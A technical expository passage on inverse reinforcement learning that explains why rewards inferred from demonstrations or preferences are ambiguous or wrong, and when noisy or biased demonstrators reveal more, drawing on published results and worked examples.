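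A small shortfall doesn't make a reward accurate either, as another of their examples shows. A diner always eats a muffin, and her true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for cake and −1 for vegetable soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1. Another gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1. Under either candidate, eating the muffin falls 0.01 short of the best choice. But a learner trained on the first candidate eats cake and loses 0.01 in true return, while a learner trained on the second eats soup and loses 2. Because the diner always eats the muffin, more demonstrations would not show which candidate is better.

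### Why unlimited recordings do not help

Lazzati and colleagues also proved that, because of this ambiguity, no algorithm can be guaranteed to return a single reward under which every policy's return is within a chosen ε of its true return. This holds even when the algorithm knows exactly how actions change the state and knows the demonstrator's whole policy, which is equivalent to having unlimited recordings. The proof assumes that the task has a fixed number of steps, that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, and that the algorithm has no other information about the reward.

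The proof relies on the fact that, for any reward the algorithm returns, the feasible set contains another reward at some distance c from it. Both explain the demonstrator's policy equally well, so the other one might be the true reward. If it is, the algorithm's error is c, so it misses any error target ε smaller than c.

This standard of accuracy is so strict that even harmless differences, such as doubling every reward, count as errors. Such differences would be enough to prove the theorem, so the theorem alone does not show that the ambiguity is dangerous. The closed-road example shows the danger, because the options rank differently under the two sets of weights.

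Lazzati and colleagues then ask whether a weaker condition could make a learned reward safe to train on. They conclude that a guarantee requires every policy that comes close to the best learned return to visit states and actions in nearly the same proportions as the demonstrator. It is not enough for the demonstrator's policy to be optimal under the learned reward, because other policies may tie with it, as they all do when the reward is zero everywhere. Even if the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one, learners usually settle for a nearly optimal policy, which might be one that takes the ice. A reward that meets their condition protects the learner by keeping it on the demonstrator's route, so it does not help when that route is closed.

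Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that explores the environment, queries the demonstrator and estimates rewards accurately for all policies. Guarantees like this are compatible with the impossibility result because, as Lazzati and colleagues explain, such algorithms estimate the formula for the feasible set. Given V and ζ, the algorithm returns nearly the same reward as the formula would give with the true dynamics. Recovering the true reward this way would require already knowing its V and ζ.

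Zhao and colleagues also find that training on an inaccurate reward is safe when the learned reward is accurate for one near-optimal policy and does not exceed the true reward anywhere. The first condition keeps the optimal-policy term in the regret bound small, and the second prevents the learner term from being positive. But demonstrations of optimal behaviour cannot confirm that the second condition holds, since the true penalties may be larger than the algorithm assumes.

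### When the algorithm does not know where other actions lead

The impossibility result assumes that the algorithm fully knows the dynamics. In many applications it has only the recordings, which show where the demonstrator's own actions lead. *Offline Inverse RL* examines this harder case for tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps. It assumes that the demonstrator is exactly optimal and always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

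The first negative result is that an algorithm cannot learn the feasible set when the data cover only part of the task. Whether a reward is feasible depends on where the untried actions lead, and more recordings of the same route never show that. Lazzati and colleagues instead use two sets. The strict set contains the rewards feasible under every model of the dynamics that agrees with the data, and the loose set contains those feasible under at least one such model. The true feasible set contains the strict set and is contained in the loose set.

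The strict set contains the rewards that the algorithm can be sure are feasible. The second negative result is that, if the data come only from the demonstrator, every reward in this set makes the demonstrator's action at least as rewarding immediately as any other action in the same state.

Suppose a driver brakes, and a candidate reward function gives accelerating a higher immediate reward than braking. This candidate can explain the braking only if accelerating leads to a worse state. The recordings never show where accelerating leads, so it might lead to the same next state as braking. Accelerating would then be better, and the candidate would not be feasible. Yet the true reward may well have this form, since braking often gives a slightly lower reward now but prevents a collision later.

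The strict set therefore excludes every reward under which the demonstrator makes a short-term sacrifice. Lazzati and colleagues observe that this brings IRL closer to behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions without inferring a reward. The strict set always contains the reward that gives 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all other actions. Under this reward, a learner that leaves the recorded route should return to it as fast as possible, even if that means crossing ice.

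Data about the other actions can remove this restriction. If the algorithm knows where an untried action leads, and it leads somewhere different from the demonstrator's action, the strict set includes a reward that gives the untried action the higher immediate reward. The extra data can come from any policy that tries the action, even one that drives badly, and need not include rewards. These data show only where the action leads, so the size of ζ remains unknown.

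### Rules for choosing one reward

Most IRL algorithms use some rule to choose a single reward. Metelli and colleagues mention rules based on margins and entropy. Another option is to prefer simple rewards, such as those with small weights.

A margin rule picks the reward under which the demonstrator's choice beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Doubling all the weights doubles the margin, so the rule has to limit their size, for example by taking the smallest weights that put the demonstrator's choice at least 1 ahead of every alternative. For the driver who always takes the road, these weights are (1, −1.5, −2).

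The learned reward gives the grass shortcut, the ice shortcut and staying put a return of 0 each. If the road closes, the learner has no reason to prefer any of them, and choosing at random would give it an average true return of about −1.17. The learned penalty on ice is just large enough to offset the shortcut's extra progress and leave a margin of 1, so it depends on the learning rule and the route's progress, not on how dangerous ice is.

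Requiring small weights in this calculation already favors simple rewards. On its own, this preference would select a reward of zero, which fits the demonstrations and has the smallest possible weights. A useful answer also requires a margin or some other constraint on the fit.

Maximum-entropy IRL fits reward weights so that its policy matches the demonstrators' average features. With finite weights, the policy gives every option some probability, so it can never exactly match a driver who always takes the road. The weights therefore keep growing during training, and the final reward depends on when the engineer stops or on how heavily the algorithm penalises large weights. If the driver sometimes takes each of the other routes, finite weights can match the data, and the frequencies determine the reward gaps between the options. This inference assumes that people make worse mistakes less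 often, in the exact proportions the model specifies.

Engineers can also shrink the feasible set by allowing only certain kinds of reward. Metelli and colleagues proved that, without such restrictions, a small error in the estimated dynamics changes the feasible set only slightly. They also gave counterexamples showing that this can fail under three common restrictions: rewards that depend only on the state, reward functions that stay the same at every time step, and rewards with a minimum margin.

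In the counterexample for state-only rewards, the demonstrator's action leads to a particular state slightly more often than the alternative does, so that state must be at least as good as the other possible outcome. If the algorithm slightly underestimates that probability, it infers the opposite preference. On a scale from −1 to 1, some rewards in the correct set are then at least 1 away from every reward in the estimated set, however small the error.

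### Recovering the reward from a noisy demonstrator

Much of the ambiguity disappears if the demonstrator makes mistakes in a known way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, except that an action's value includes a bonus for acting randomly later on, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Under this assumption, the natural logarithm of an action's probability equals its value minus a quantity V(s) that is the same for all actions in the state. The reward then has the form

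$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. This resembles the formula for the feasible set, except that log π(a | s) replaces the unknown penalty −ζ, and the algorithm can estimate it from the recordings. Only the shaping terms remain undetermined.

To fix them, the researcher adds a normalisation, which sets the average reward in each state under a chosen reference distribution over the actions. The simplest kind sets the reward of one action, called the anchor. In the four-route example, a natural anchor is staying put, with a reward of 0. A driver with β = 1 takes the ice about 5 times for every 100 times he stays put. The logarithm of that ratio is −3, the true return of the ice shortcut.

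The paper's method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to estimate the demonstrator's action probabilities. It then uses regression to solve for the value function that satisfies the normalisation, and calculates the reward from the probabilities and the value function. The normalisation is important if the learner will face different dynamics or a different discount factor from the demonstrator. If both are the same, it is unnecessary because the logarithm of the action probabilities already ranks all policies correctly.

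The method depends on the model of the demonstrator's mistakes. The paper points out that this model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, so a good fit does not confirm that the model is right. If the driver avoids ice out of habit, the method still returns a definite reward, which may not be the driver's. Behaviour alone also does not determine the reward's scale.

The paper bounds the error in the recovered reward as follows:

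$$\lVert R - \hat R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{C_{\text{act}}}\left\{\varepsilon_Q + \left(1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\varepsilon_\pi\right\}$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error over the demonstrator's data. On the right, ε_π is the error in the estimated log-probabilities and ε_Q is the error from the regression step. C_act and C_cov describe coverage and are related to the concentrability coefficient. C_act is the largest ratio between an action's probability under the reference distribution and its probability under the demonstrator's policy. C_cov multiplies C_act by two ratios between distributions of states. One compares the states the reference policy would visit in the long run with those in the data, and the other compares the states one step after the data with the same long-run states.

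Suppose γ is 0.9, both state ratios are 1, and the normalisation uses an anchor action. If the demonstrator takes the anchor a quarter of the time in every state, C_act and C_cov are both 4, and the bound multiplies ε_π by 2 × (1 + 18) = 38. If the demonstrator takes it 1 per cent of the time, both constants are 100 and the multiplier is 10 × (1 + 90) = 910.

A more detailed version of the bound shows why it is difficult to learn from near-optimal demonstrators. Part of the error grows with 1/√(pn), where p is the probability of the least likely action and n is the number of recorded steps. If p falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, keeping that part constant takes 100 times as many steps. A driver with β = 3 takes the ice on only about one trip in 170,000. For an exactly optimal driver, p is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

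In simulations, thin coverage reduced accuracy less than the bound allows. The simulations used an artificial task in which the anchor action earns 0, and compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns a key quantity only from steps where the demonstrator took the anchor. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40, while keeping the number of trajectories at 2,500, reduced the recorded uses of the anchor from about 6,400 to 800. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 because its regression used all steps, whichever action the demonstrator took.

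Additional information about rewards helped further. In a version with 20 actions, replacing the anchor with average outcomes estimated from 5,000 separate trajectories lowered GenPQR's mean squared error from 0.443 to 0.210.

The bound and these error figures average over the demonstrator's behaviour, so they give little weight to rare actions. If a learned reward is correct except that its weight on ice is −1.2 instead of −5, its error for the ice shortcut is 3.8, but its root-mean-square error over the trips of the driver with β = 3 is less than 0.01.

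## How does missing coverage turn into a wrong reward?

A trained reward model returns a definite number for every state and action, including those missing from the data. That number may reflect how the model happens to extrapolate, which features always occurred together, how often the demonstrators did something, or the starting value of a weight that the data never changed.

### Extrapolation

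Suppose a driver's speed takes only the values 0, 1 and 2 in the data, in some convenient unit, and the rewards at those speeds are 0, 1 and 2. The formula r(x) = x fits the data perfectly, but so does

$$r(x) = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three speeds. At speed 4, the formula gives 6.4 if c is 0.1 and 1.6 if c is −0.1. The true reward there might be −10, if speed 4 is far over the limit. A neural network has a great many adjustable weights, and where there are no data, its output depends on their random starting values and the details of training. This is why the single networks in the two-room experiment could give very high rewards to cells in the outside room. A simpler model is more predictable but not necessarily more accurate. A straight line gives 4 at speed 4, which is also wrong.

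In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) attribute most of their method's failures to gaps in the data. The method trains a network on many tasks with known rewards. For each task, the network receives recordings of behaviour and a separate state, and learns to predict the reward in that state. On a new task, it receives only the behaviour and identifies the task from that.

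The recorded behaviour therefore need not be competent. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the recordings only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. Learners trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the initial distance on average, compared with 90 per cent for learners trained on the true reward. The recordings contained no grasping, so the network learned about grasping only from the states with reward labels.

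When the labelled states missed regions that a policy might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that a learner could exploit. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore recommend choosing labelled states that cover everywhere the learner will go. They also prove that, as the amount of data grows, the method approaches the best performance the recordings allow, under certain conditions, including that the labelled states come from the whole state space.

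They also varied the number of labels, using recordings in which the arm circled the wrong position. The table shows what share of the initial distance the learners closed.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching a goal | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

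More labels helped most when there were few tasks. This result does not isolate the effect of coverage, because extra labels also improve the fit in regions the data already cover. The pick-and-place reward is also hard to fit in any region, because it combines precise guidance for grasping with a large jump at success.

### Confounding

If two features always occur together, the data cannot show which one matters. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a large box. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit these answers perfectly using only colour.

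If the reward is a weighted sum with one feature for "large" and one for "red", the data constrain only the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 2, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit the data equally well, but the first pair gives a large blue box a reward of 2 and a small red box 0, while the second does the reverse. Choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares gives (1, 1), which gives both boxes the same reward.

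In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found an early case of missing coverage leading to a wrong reward, even though they trained the reward model on the true reward at every step. Their agent moves across a small grid to a goal block, which appears at random in one of two corners, and earns a reward of 1 when it covers the block. They recorded an expert policy and trained a network to predict the reward from images of the grid before and after each move.

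In these recordings, the goal block disappears from view exactly when the agent earns the reward. The network learned to output 1 if no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with handmade images. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal block, even though the agent had not reached anything, and close to 0 when they put a block in both corners and the agent covered one of them.

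Yet the faulty reward trained a good policy on a grid with two goal blocks. Its output was slightly negative while both blocks were visible and rose to about 0 when the agent covered one, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goal blocks. The learner would go to that object and get no true reward.

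They found something similar in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mainly on the score display. With the display present, policies trained on the learned reward scored 712, or 41 per cent as much as policies trained on the true reward. Removing the display made the reward model's output much noisier, and policies trained on it scored 540, but this was 58 per cent as much as policies trained on the true reward without the display. A reward model can therefore lose a wrong feature it depends on without the resulting policy falling further behind one trained on the true reward.

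Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found more damaging cases in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They made an expert policy act at random for anywhere from none to all of its steps, so their trajectories ranged from expert to random behaviour. They then compared pairs of these trajectories using the true reward.

In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. Most of the recorded trajectories approach the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along the line of approach, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, −|x|, which equals x when the spoon is in front. The learned reward kept increasing with x even when x was positive, so moving the spoon behind the head earned more reward than feeding the person.

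Here the model picked the right feature, and the error came partly from extrapolating it wrongly beyond the data. Removing irrelevant features from the model's input did not fix this error, but it did help in a task where a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. In that task's data, fast rotation went with slightly higher rewards. The learned reward included a small bonus for speed, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

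Leaving out a relevant feature can also shift the learned reward's weight onto other features. In another feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's input. Policies trained on the resulting reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4 per cent of trials, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model's input included the food. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of trials even when their own input left out the food.

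Later experiments reproduced the problem with planted coincidences. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. Across five runs with different random seeds, standard preference learning learned the right goal in some and the planted coincidence in others. In a task with lava, its average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, so the outcome depended heavily on chance.

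Hwang and colleagues tested the box example with simulated cubes. In each task, the larger cube had the same colour throughout training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. On a picking task, a model that predicted preferences from images was right 83.3 per cent of the time before the swap and 16.7 per cent afterwards. The two figures add up to 100, as they would if the model relied only on colour. On a pulling task, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 5.3 per cent.

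Accuracy fell less when the model received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. It dropped from 98 to 54 per cent in the picking task, but only from 100 to 98.7 per cent in a pushing task. Training one image model on four tasks that broke the link between size and colour, with the larger cube red in two and blue in two, raised its accuracy after the swap from 16.7 to 53.3 per cent in the picking task. In a separate experiment with two tasks and numerical descriptions, adding comparisons that preserved the link brought only marginal gains.

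### Frequency taken for value

Likelihood-based IRL gives high rewards to what demonstrators did often and low rewards to what they could have done but did not. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write out the maximum-entropy likelihood behind this. For n recorded trajectories with average features φ̄, it is

$$\frac{\exp\!\big(n\,w^\top\bar\phi\big)}{\Big(\int \exp\!\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\Big)^{n}}.$$

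The numerator grows with the reward of the recorded trajectories. The denominator integrates over every possible trajectory ξ, so lowering the reward of any trajectory the demonstrators did not take also raises the likelihood.

Suppose we add a bypass to the four-route example. Its true return is 1, the same as the road's, but drivers ignore it out of habit. In 100 recorded trips, they take the road 80 times and stay put 20 times. If each option has its own reward, the maximum-entropy update raises the rewards of options that drivers take more often than the current policy does and lowers the rewards of those they take less often.

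The road's reward settles at ln(80/20) = 1.39 above that of staying put. The bypass, the grass shortcut and the ice shortcut never appear in the data, so every update lowers their rewards. A penalty on large rewards would stop the fall, but the three options would still end up with the same reward, because nothing in the data distinguishes the ice, which is dangerous, from the bypass, which is merely unnecessary.

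The resulting reward makes a learner too cautious but does not lead it onto the ice. If the road closes, staying put has the highest learned reward, although it returns 0 and the bypass would return 1. In the regret bound, this error appears in the optimal-policy term, because the learned reward undervalues the best remaining option.

Choice frequencies reveal values if the demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational and there are enough recordings, but learning from a skilled driver may take a great many. With the original four options, a driver with β = 3 takes the grass shortcut on about 1 trip in 100 and the ice shortcut far less often. There is a 59 per cent chance that 50 recorded trips include neither. Maximising the likelihood then lowers the estimated returns of both shortcuts without limit, even though their true returns differ by 2.5.

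Rare situations do not cause the same problem if the algorithm has an accurate model of the environment. Drivers seldom swerve around a fallen tree because trees seldom fall, but the policy implied by the current reward also encounters few fallen trees. The update therefore lowers the reward for something only if the demonstrators choose it less often than the policy does.

### Absence from the design setting

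If the demonstrators' environment contains no ice, the maximum-entropy update cannot learn that they avoid it. Their total for the ice feature is 0, and so is the total for every policy the algorithm compares with theirs, so the weight on ice stays at its starting value however many trips the algorithm receives. When the learner later encounters ice, its reward there depends on that starting value.

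Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the same gap in rewards that people write by hand. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward on a map of dirt and grass without considering lava. Once deployed, the robot operates on a map with 5 per cent lava. Since every weight on lava produces the same behaviour on the first map, the designer's tests cannot show that her weight is wrong.

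Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour on the map she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here w̃ and w\* are the weights of the written and true rewards, and φ̃ is the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the training map. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Since φ̃ contains no lava, candidate rewards with very different weights on lava remain equally plausible. The robot samples a set of plausible rewards and plans a route that does well under the worst of them.

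The same calculation applies to the driver. Suppose the weight on ice could plausibly be −5, 0 or 5, and the other weights are known. The ice shortcut then returns −3, 2 or 7, while the road always returns 1. A driver who plans for the worst case takes the road, but one who arbitrarily assumes a weight of 0 takes the ice.

In the simulations, robots that followed the written reward literally entered lava more often than those that allowed for uncertainty. This was true even in a harder version without a lava detector. The robot instead received 50 numerical measurements of each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted her reward only to examples of dirt, grass and target. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

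Another version combined the missing terrain with confounding. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell on the training map, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The cautious robot went to a target where the two readings matched.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot, because it plans for the worst case, would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The worst case also depends on which outcome counts as zero, because adding the same constant to every option's features can change which option looks safest. In their preliminary tests, robots did best when the zero point was the average behaviour on the training map. The researchers suggest this worked because the new maps usually had a route much like the familiar ones.

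### What carries over to demonstrations

Most of these experiments did not infer a reward from demonstrations alone. Schwarzer and colleagues used labelled rewards as well as recorded behaviour, and Michaud and colleagues supplied the true reward for every recorded step. The other experiments on confounding used comparisons between trajectories. These results show that a reward model can be wrong even when its training data gives more direct information about rewards than demonstrations do, but they do not show how often IRL makes the same mistakes.

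The lava experiment is the closest to IRL because one of the two approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested turns the written reward into imaginary demonstrations. It computes how a robot would behave under that reward on the training map, then runs maximum-entropy IRL as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times. Real demonstrations from a map without lava would leave the weight on lava just as uncertain.

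Confounding may work differently in IRL, because many IRL algorithms also examine behaviour that the demonstrators did not choose. If an algorithm with a simulator trained a policy on the faulty reward in the feeding task, the policy could move the spoon behind the person's head. The demonstrators never do this, so the next update would lower the reward there. Neither a model trained once on a fixed set of comparisons nor an IRL algorithm that has only the recordings can test its reward this way. Even with a simulator, an algorithm cannot separate features that also occur together in everything the simulator can produce, such as size and colour when every large cube is red.

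*Masked IRL* (2025) says that rewards learned from demonstrations often depend on spurious correlations, and that demonstrations diverse enough to prevent this are costly to collect. It instead uses a language model to identify from an instruction which parts of the state are relevant. Training then penalises the reward model for responding to the other parts.

Confusing frequency with value, by contrast, is specific to demonstrations. A person comparing the bypass with the ice shortcut can say the bypass is better even if no driver takes either one.

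### Why optimisation makes these errors count

A learner looks for the option with the highest learned reward, so it tends to find the errors that are most favourable. Suppose one well-covered option is worth 1 and the model estimates it exactly. Twenty uncovered options are each worth 0, and their estimates have independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A given uncovered option's estimate stays below 1 with probability 0.841. The learner therefore prefers one of the uncovered options with probability

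$$1 - 0.841^{20} \approx 0.97.$$

A wrong choice loses 1 in true return. The estimates for the twenty uncovered options are correct on average, but the highest of them averages about 1.9. The probability of a wrong choice is 97 per cent with twenty uncovered options, 58 per cent with five and 16 per cent with one. Halving the standard deviation of the errors lowers the figure for twenty options to 37 per cent.

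The errors of a real reward model are rarely independent. If all twenty options shared the same error, the probability would fall back to 16 per cent. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that the estimates are centred on the true values, which nothing ensures when the model has no data about an option. If the twenty options were really worth −3 and the model's estimates were still scattered around 0, the learner would make the wrong choice just as often and lose 4 each time.

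Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. For each task, they learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on that reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | Learned return, policy trained on true reward | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
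|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the less successful policy has the higher learned return, so its training worked as intended and the fault lies in the reward. The learned reward could still be highly accurate on the new comparisons because they came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. The problem was milder for a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the largest set of comparisons, the learned reward correctly ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the policy trained on the learned reward.

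Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned rewards and the true reward. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the reward model's training distribution (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states the learner visited (0.707 against 0.598). Similarly, in the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward on the training distribution than one learned from perfect comparisons, but further from it on the states the learner visited. In both cases, choosing the model that fit the data best would have meant choosing the worse reward.

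They tried two remedies. One subtracted a penalty from the reward when a previously trained classifier classified the learner's behaviour as different from the training data. Performance got worse, apparently because the learner also exploited the classifier's errors. The other added comparisons involving ten trajectories from the newest policy, retrained the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model still predicted held-out comparisons accurately, but the policies trained on it still performed poorly.

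## When does imperfect behaviour reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour?

Near-optimal drivers give little evidence about how bad the ice is because they hardly ever drive on it. Less careful drivers do drive on it, and how often they do can show how bad they think it is. This only works if they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

A Boltzmann-rational driver meets this condition, so if β is known, the frequencies of the four options reveal the differences between their true returns. Another driver picks one of the four options at random on 8 per cent of trips and otherwise takes the road, so the grass shortcut, the ice shortcut and staying put each account for 2 per cent of trips. A Boltzmann model fitted to these trips correctly ranks the road first but gives the other three options equal returns, because the random trips cover the ice but don't depend on its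 penalty.

### How much one choice reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. It is the variance, across possible observations, of the slope of an observation's log-probability with respect to that number. With n independent observations, each carrying information I, the typical error of a good estimate is about 1/√(nI).

For a one-step Boltzmann choice, the log-probability of option a is

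$$\log P(a) = \beta\, w^\top\phi(a) - \log \sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, w^\top\phi(a')}.$$

Its slope with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w \log P(a) = \beta\,\big(\phi(a) - \mathbb{E}[\phi]\big),$$

where the expectation is over the demonstrator's own choices. The slope averages zero, so its variance gives the information directly:

$$I(w) = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi).$$

The most informative β is an intermediate value. As β grows, the driver takes the road almost every time, so the features hardly vary and the covariance shrinks towards zero. As β approaches 0, the driver tries everything, but the choices depend so little on the reward that the factor β² removes the benefit of the added variation.

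The ice feature is 1 for the ice shortcut and 0 for everything else. If the driver takes that shortcut with probability p, the diagonal entry for the ice weight is β²p(1 − p). The table gives the diagonal entries for the ice and progress weights, along with the driver's average true return.

| β | Average true return | Trips over ice | Information about ice weight, per choice | Information about progress weight, per choice |
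|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.08 | 1 in 9 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 1 in 23 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1 in 88 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1 in 170,000 | 0.00005 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1 in 490 million | 0.00000005 | 0.17 |

The driver who reveals the most about ice earns about a quarter of the return of the best driver in the table. The driver who reveals the most about the progress weight is much better, with a β of about 2.3.

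The difference arises because the weights affect gaps in return of different sizes. For two options whose returns differ by Δ, choices give the most information about the gap when β is about 2.4/Δ, at which point the demonstrator picks the worse option about once in 12 choices. This suggests a β of 0.6 for comparing the road with the ice shortcut, which it beats by 4, and 2.4 for comparing the road with staying put, which it beats by 1. No single level of skill is best for learning the whole reward, because careful demonstrators' choices reveal small gaps but only careless demonstrators' choices reveal large ones.

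The diagonal entries assume the other two weights are known. If the algorithm has to estimate all three together, the information about the ice weight falls to about 0.010 at both β = 0.6 and β = 1, and the best β is about 0.8. The same trade-off applies in tasks with many steps, where the discounted feature totals that follow from an option replace the option's own features.

### Replacing half of the careful drivers

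Information from independent choices adds up. If demonstrator i makes n_i choices with a known β_i, the total is

$$I_{\text{total}}(w) = \sum_i n_i\,\beta_i^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_i(\phi).$$

With 1,000 choices at β = 5, the formula gives a typical error of about 140 for the ice weight, whose true value is −5, because the choices contain so little information about it. If drivers with β = 1 make half of the choices, the error falls to about 0.42. Their 500 less careful trips include about six over the ice on average, with only a 0.3 per cent chance of none. The error for the progress weight also falls slightly, from 0.077 to 0.069.

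The 1,000 careful trips still put an upper limit on the ice weight. If the ice shortcut returned more than about −0.16, drivers with β = 5 would have at least a 95 per cent chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 trips. None of them took it, which suggests a weight below about −2.2, low enough to show that staying put is better. As with exactly optimal drivers, there is no lower limit, so the algorithm cannot determine how much progress would justify crossing the ice.

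Replacing good demonstrations with worse ones can also make part of the learned reward less accurate. Drivers with β = 3 are more informative about progress than drivers with β = 1, so exchanging half of 1,000 choices at β = 3 for choices at β = 1 raises the error in the progress weight from 0.048 to 0.054, while the error in the ice weight falls from 4.4 to 0.42. The exchange is worthwhile if the learner may have to deal with ice, but not if it will only ever choose between the road and staying put.

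All of these figures assume that the algorithm knows each driver's β and that the Boltzmann formula is correct.

### Mistakes that are not random

People's mistakes often follow a pattern. They may plan only a few steps ahead or overestimate how often things will go well. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested whether such biases make the reward easier or harder to infer when the algorithm knows exactly what the bias is.

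Chan and colleagues simulated the demonstrators, because nobody knows a real person's true reward or can assign that person a bias. A rational planner repeatedly calculates the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, until the values stop changing. They altered one part of this calculation at a time.

| Planner | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
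| Boltzmann | Averages over actions, favouring better ones, and then chooses with Boltzmann probabilities |
| Illusion of control | Raises the probability of each outcome to a power n and rescales, so that a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain and a small n makes all possible outcomes seem equally likely |
| Optimism or pessimism | Inflates the probability of good outcomes or of bad ones, to a degree set by ω |
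| Prospect bias | Takes logarithms of gains and losses and gives losses a different weight |
| Extremal | Seeks the highest single reward instead of the highest sum |
| Myopic discount | Uses too low a discount factor |
| Myopic horizon | Ignores everything more than h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the distant future gently |

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Every action led to one of two random next states. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. For each planner, the researchers sampled trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly to get a probability for every candidate. Because this calculation adds no inference error, any difference between planners must come from their behaviour.

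They scored the result by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward, so lower is better. An algorithm that assigned equal probability to all 64 candidates would have a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16.

Many settings of the biases made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. But given enough data, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that beat the rational planner, and the advantage was greatest with 30 steps. Optimism with ω = 3.16 performed best, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann choice with β = 10. The statistical comparison used the best setting for each type, so it shows that some amount of these biases helps, but not that a typical amount does.

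A second experiment suggests why. On a five-by-five grid with slippery ice, holes and two reward cells, a rational demonstrator takes a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. An observer can therefore infer the nearer reward's value from the short-sighted demonstrator's mistake, but not from the rational demonstrator's detour.

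### Two proofs about informative mistakes

Chan and colleagues measured this advantage by mutual information, which is how much knowing the demonstrator's policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. They also proved that, with N equally likely candidate rewards, the advantage can reach log N, the largest value possible.

Their first proposition is that there are tasks of any size in which rational behaviour has zero mutual information with the reward, while the behaviour of some deterministic irrational planner has the maximum possible. In the proof, one action always earns a positive reward θ and every other action earns nothing. A rational demonstrator takes the rewarded action whatever θ is. The irrational planner follows a different policy for each θ, so its policy identifies θ. The researchers call this kind of irrationality contrived.

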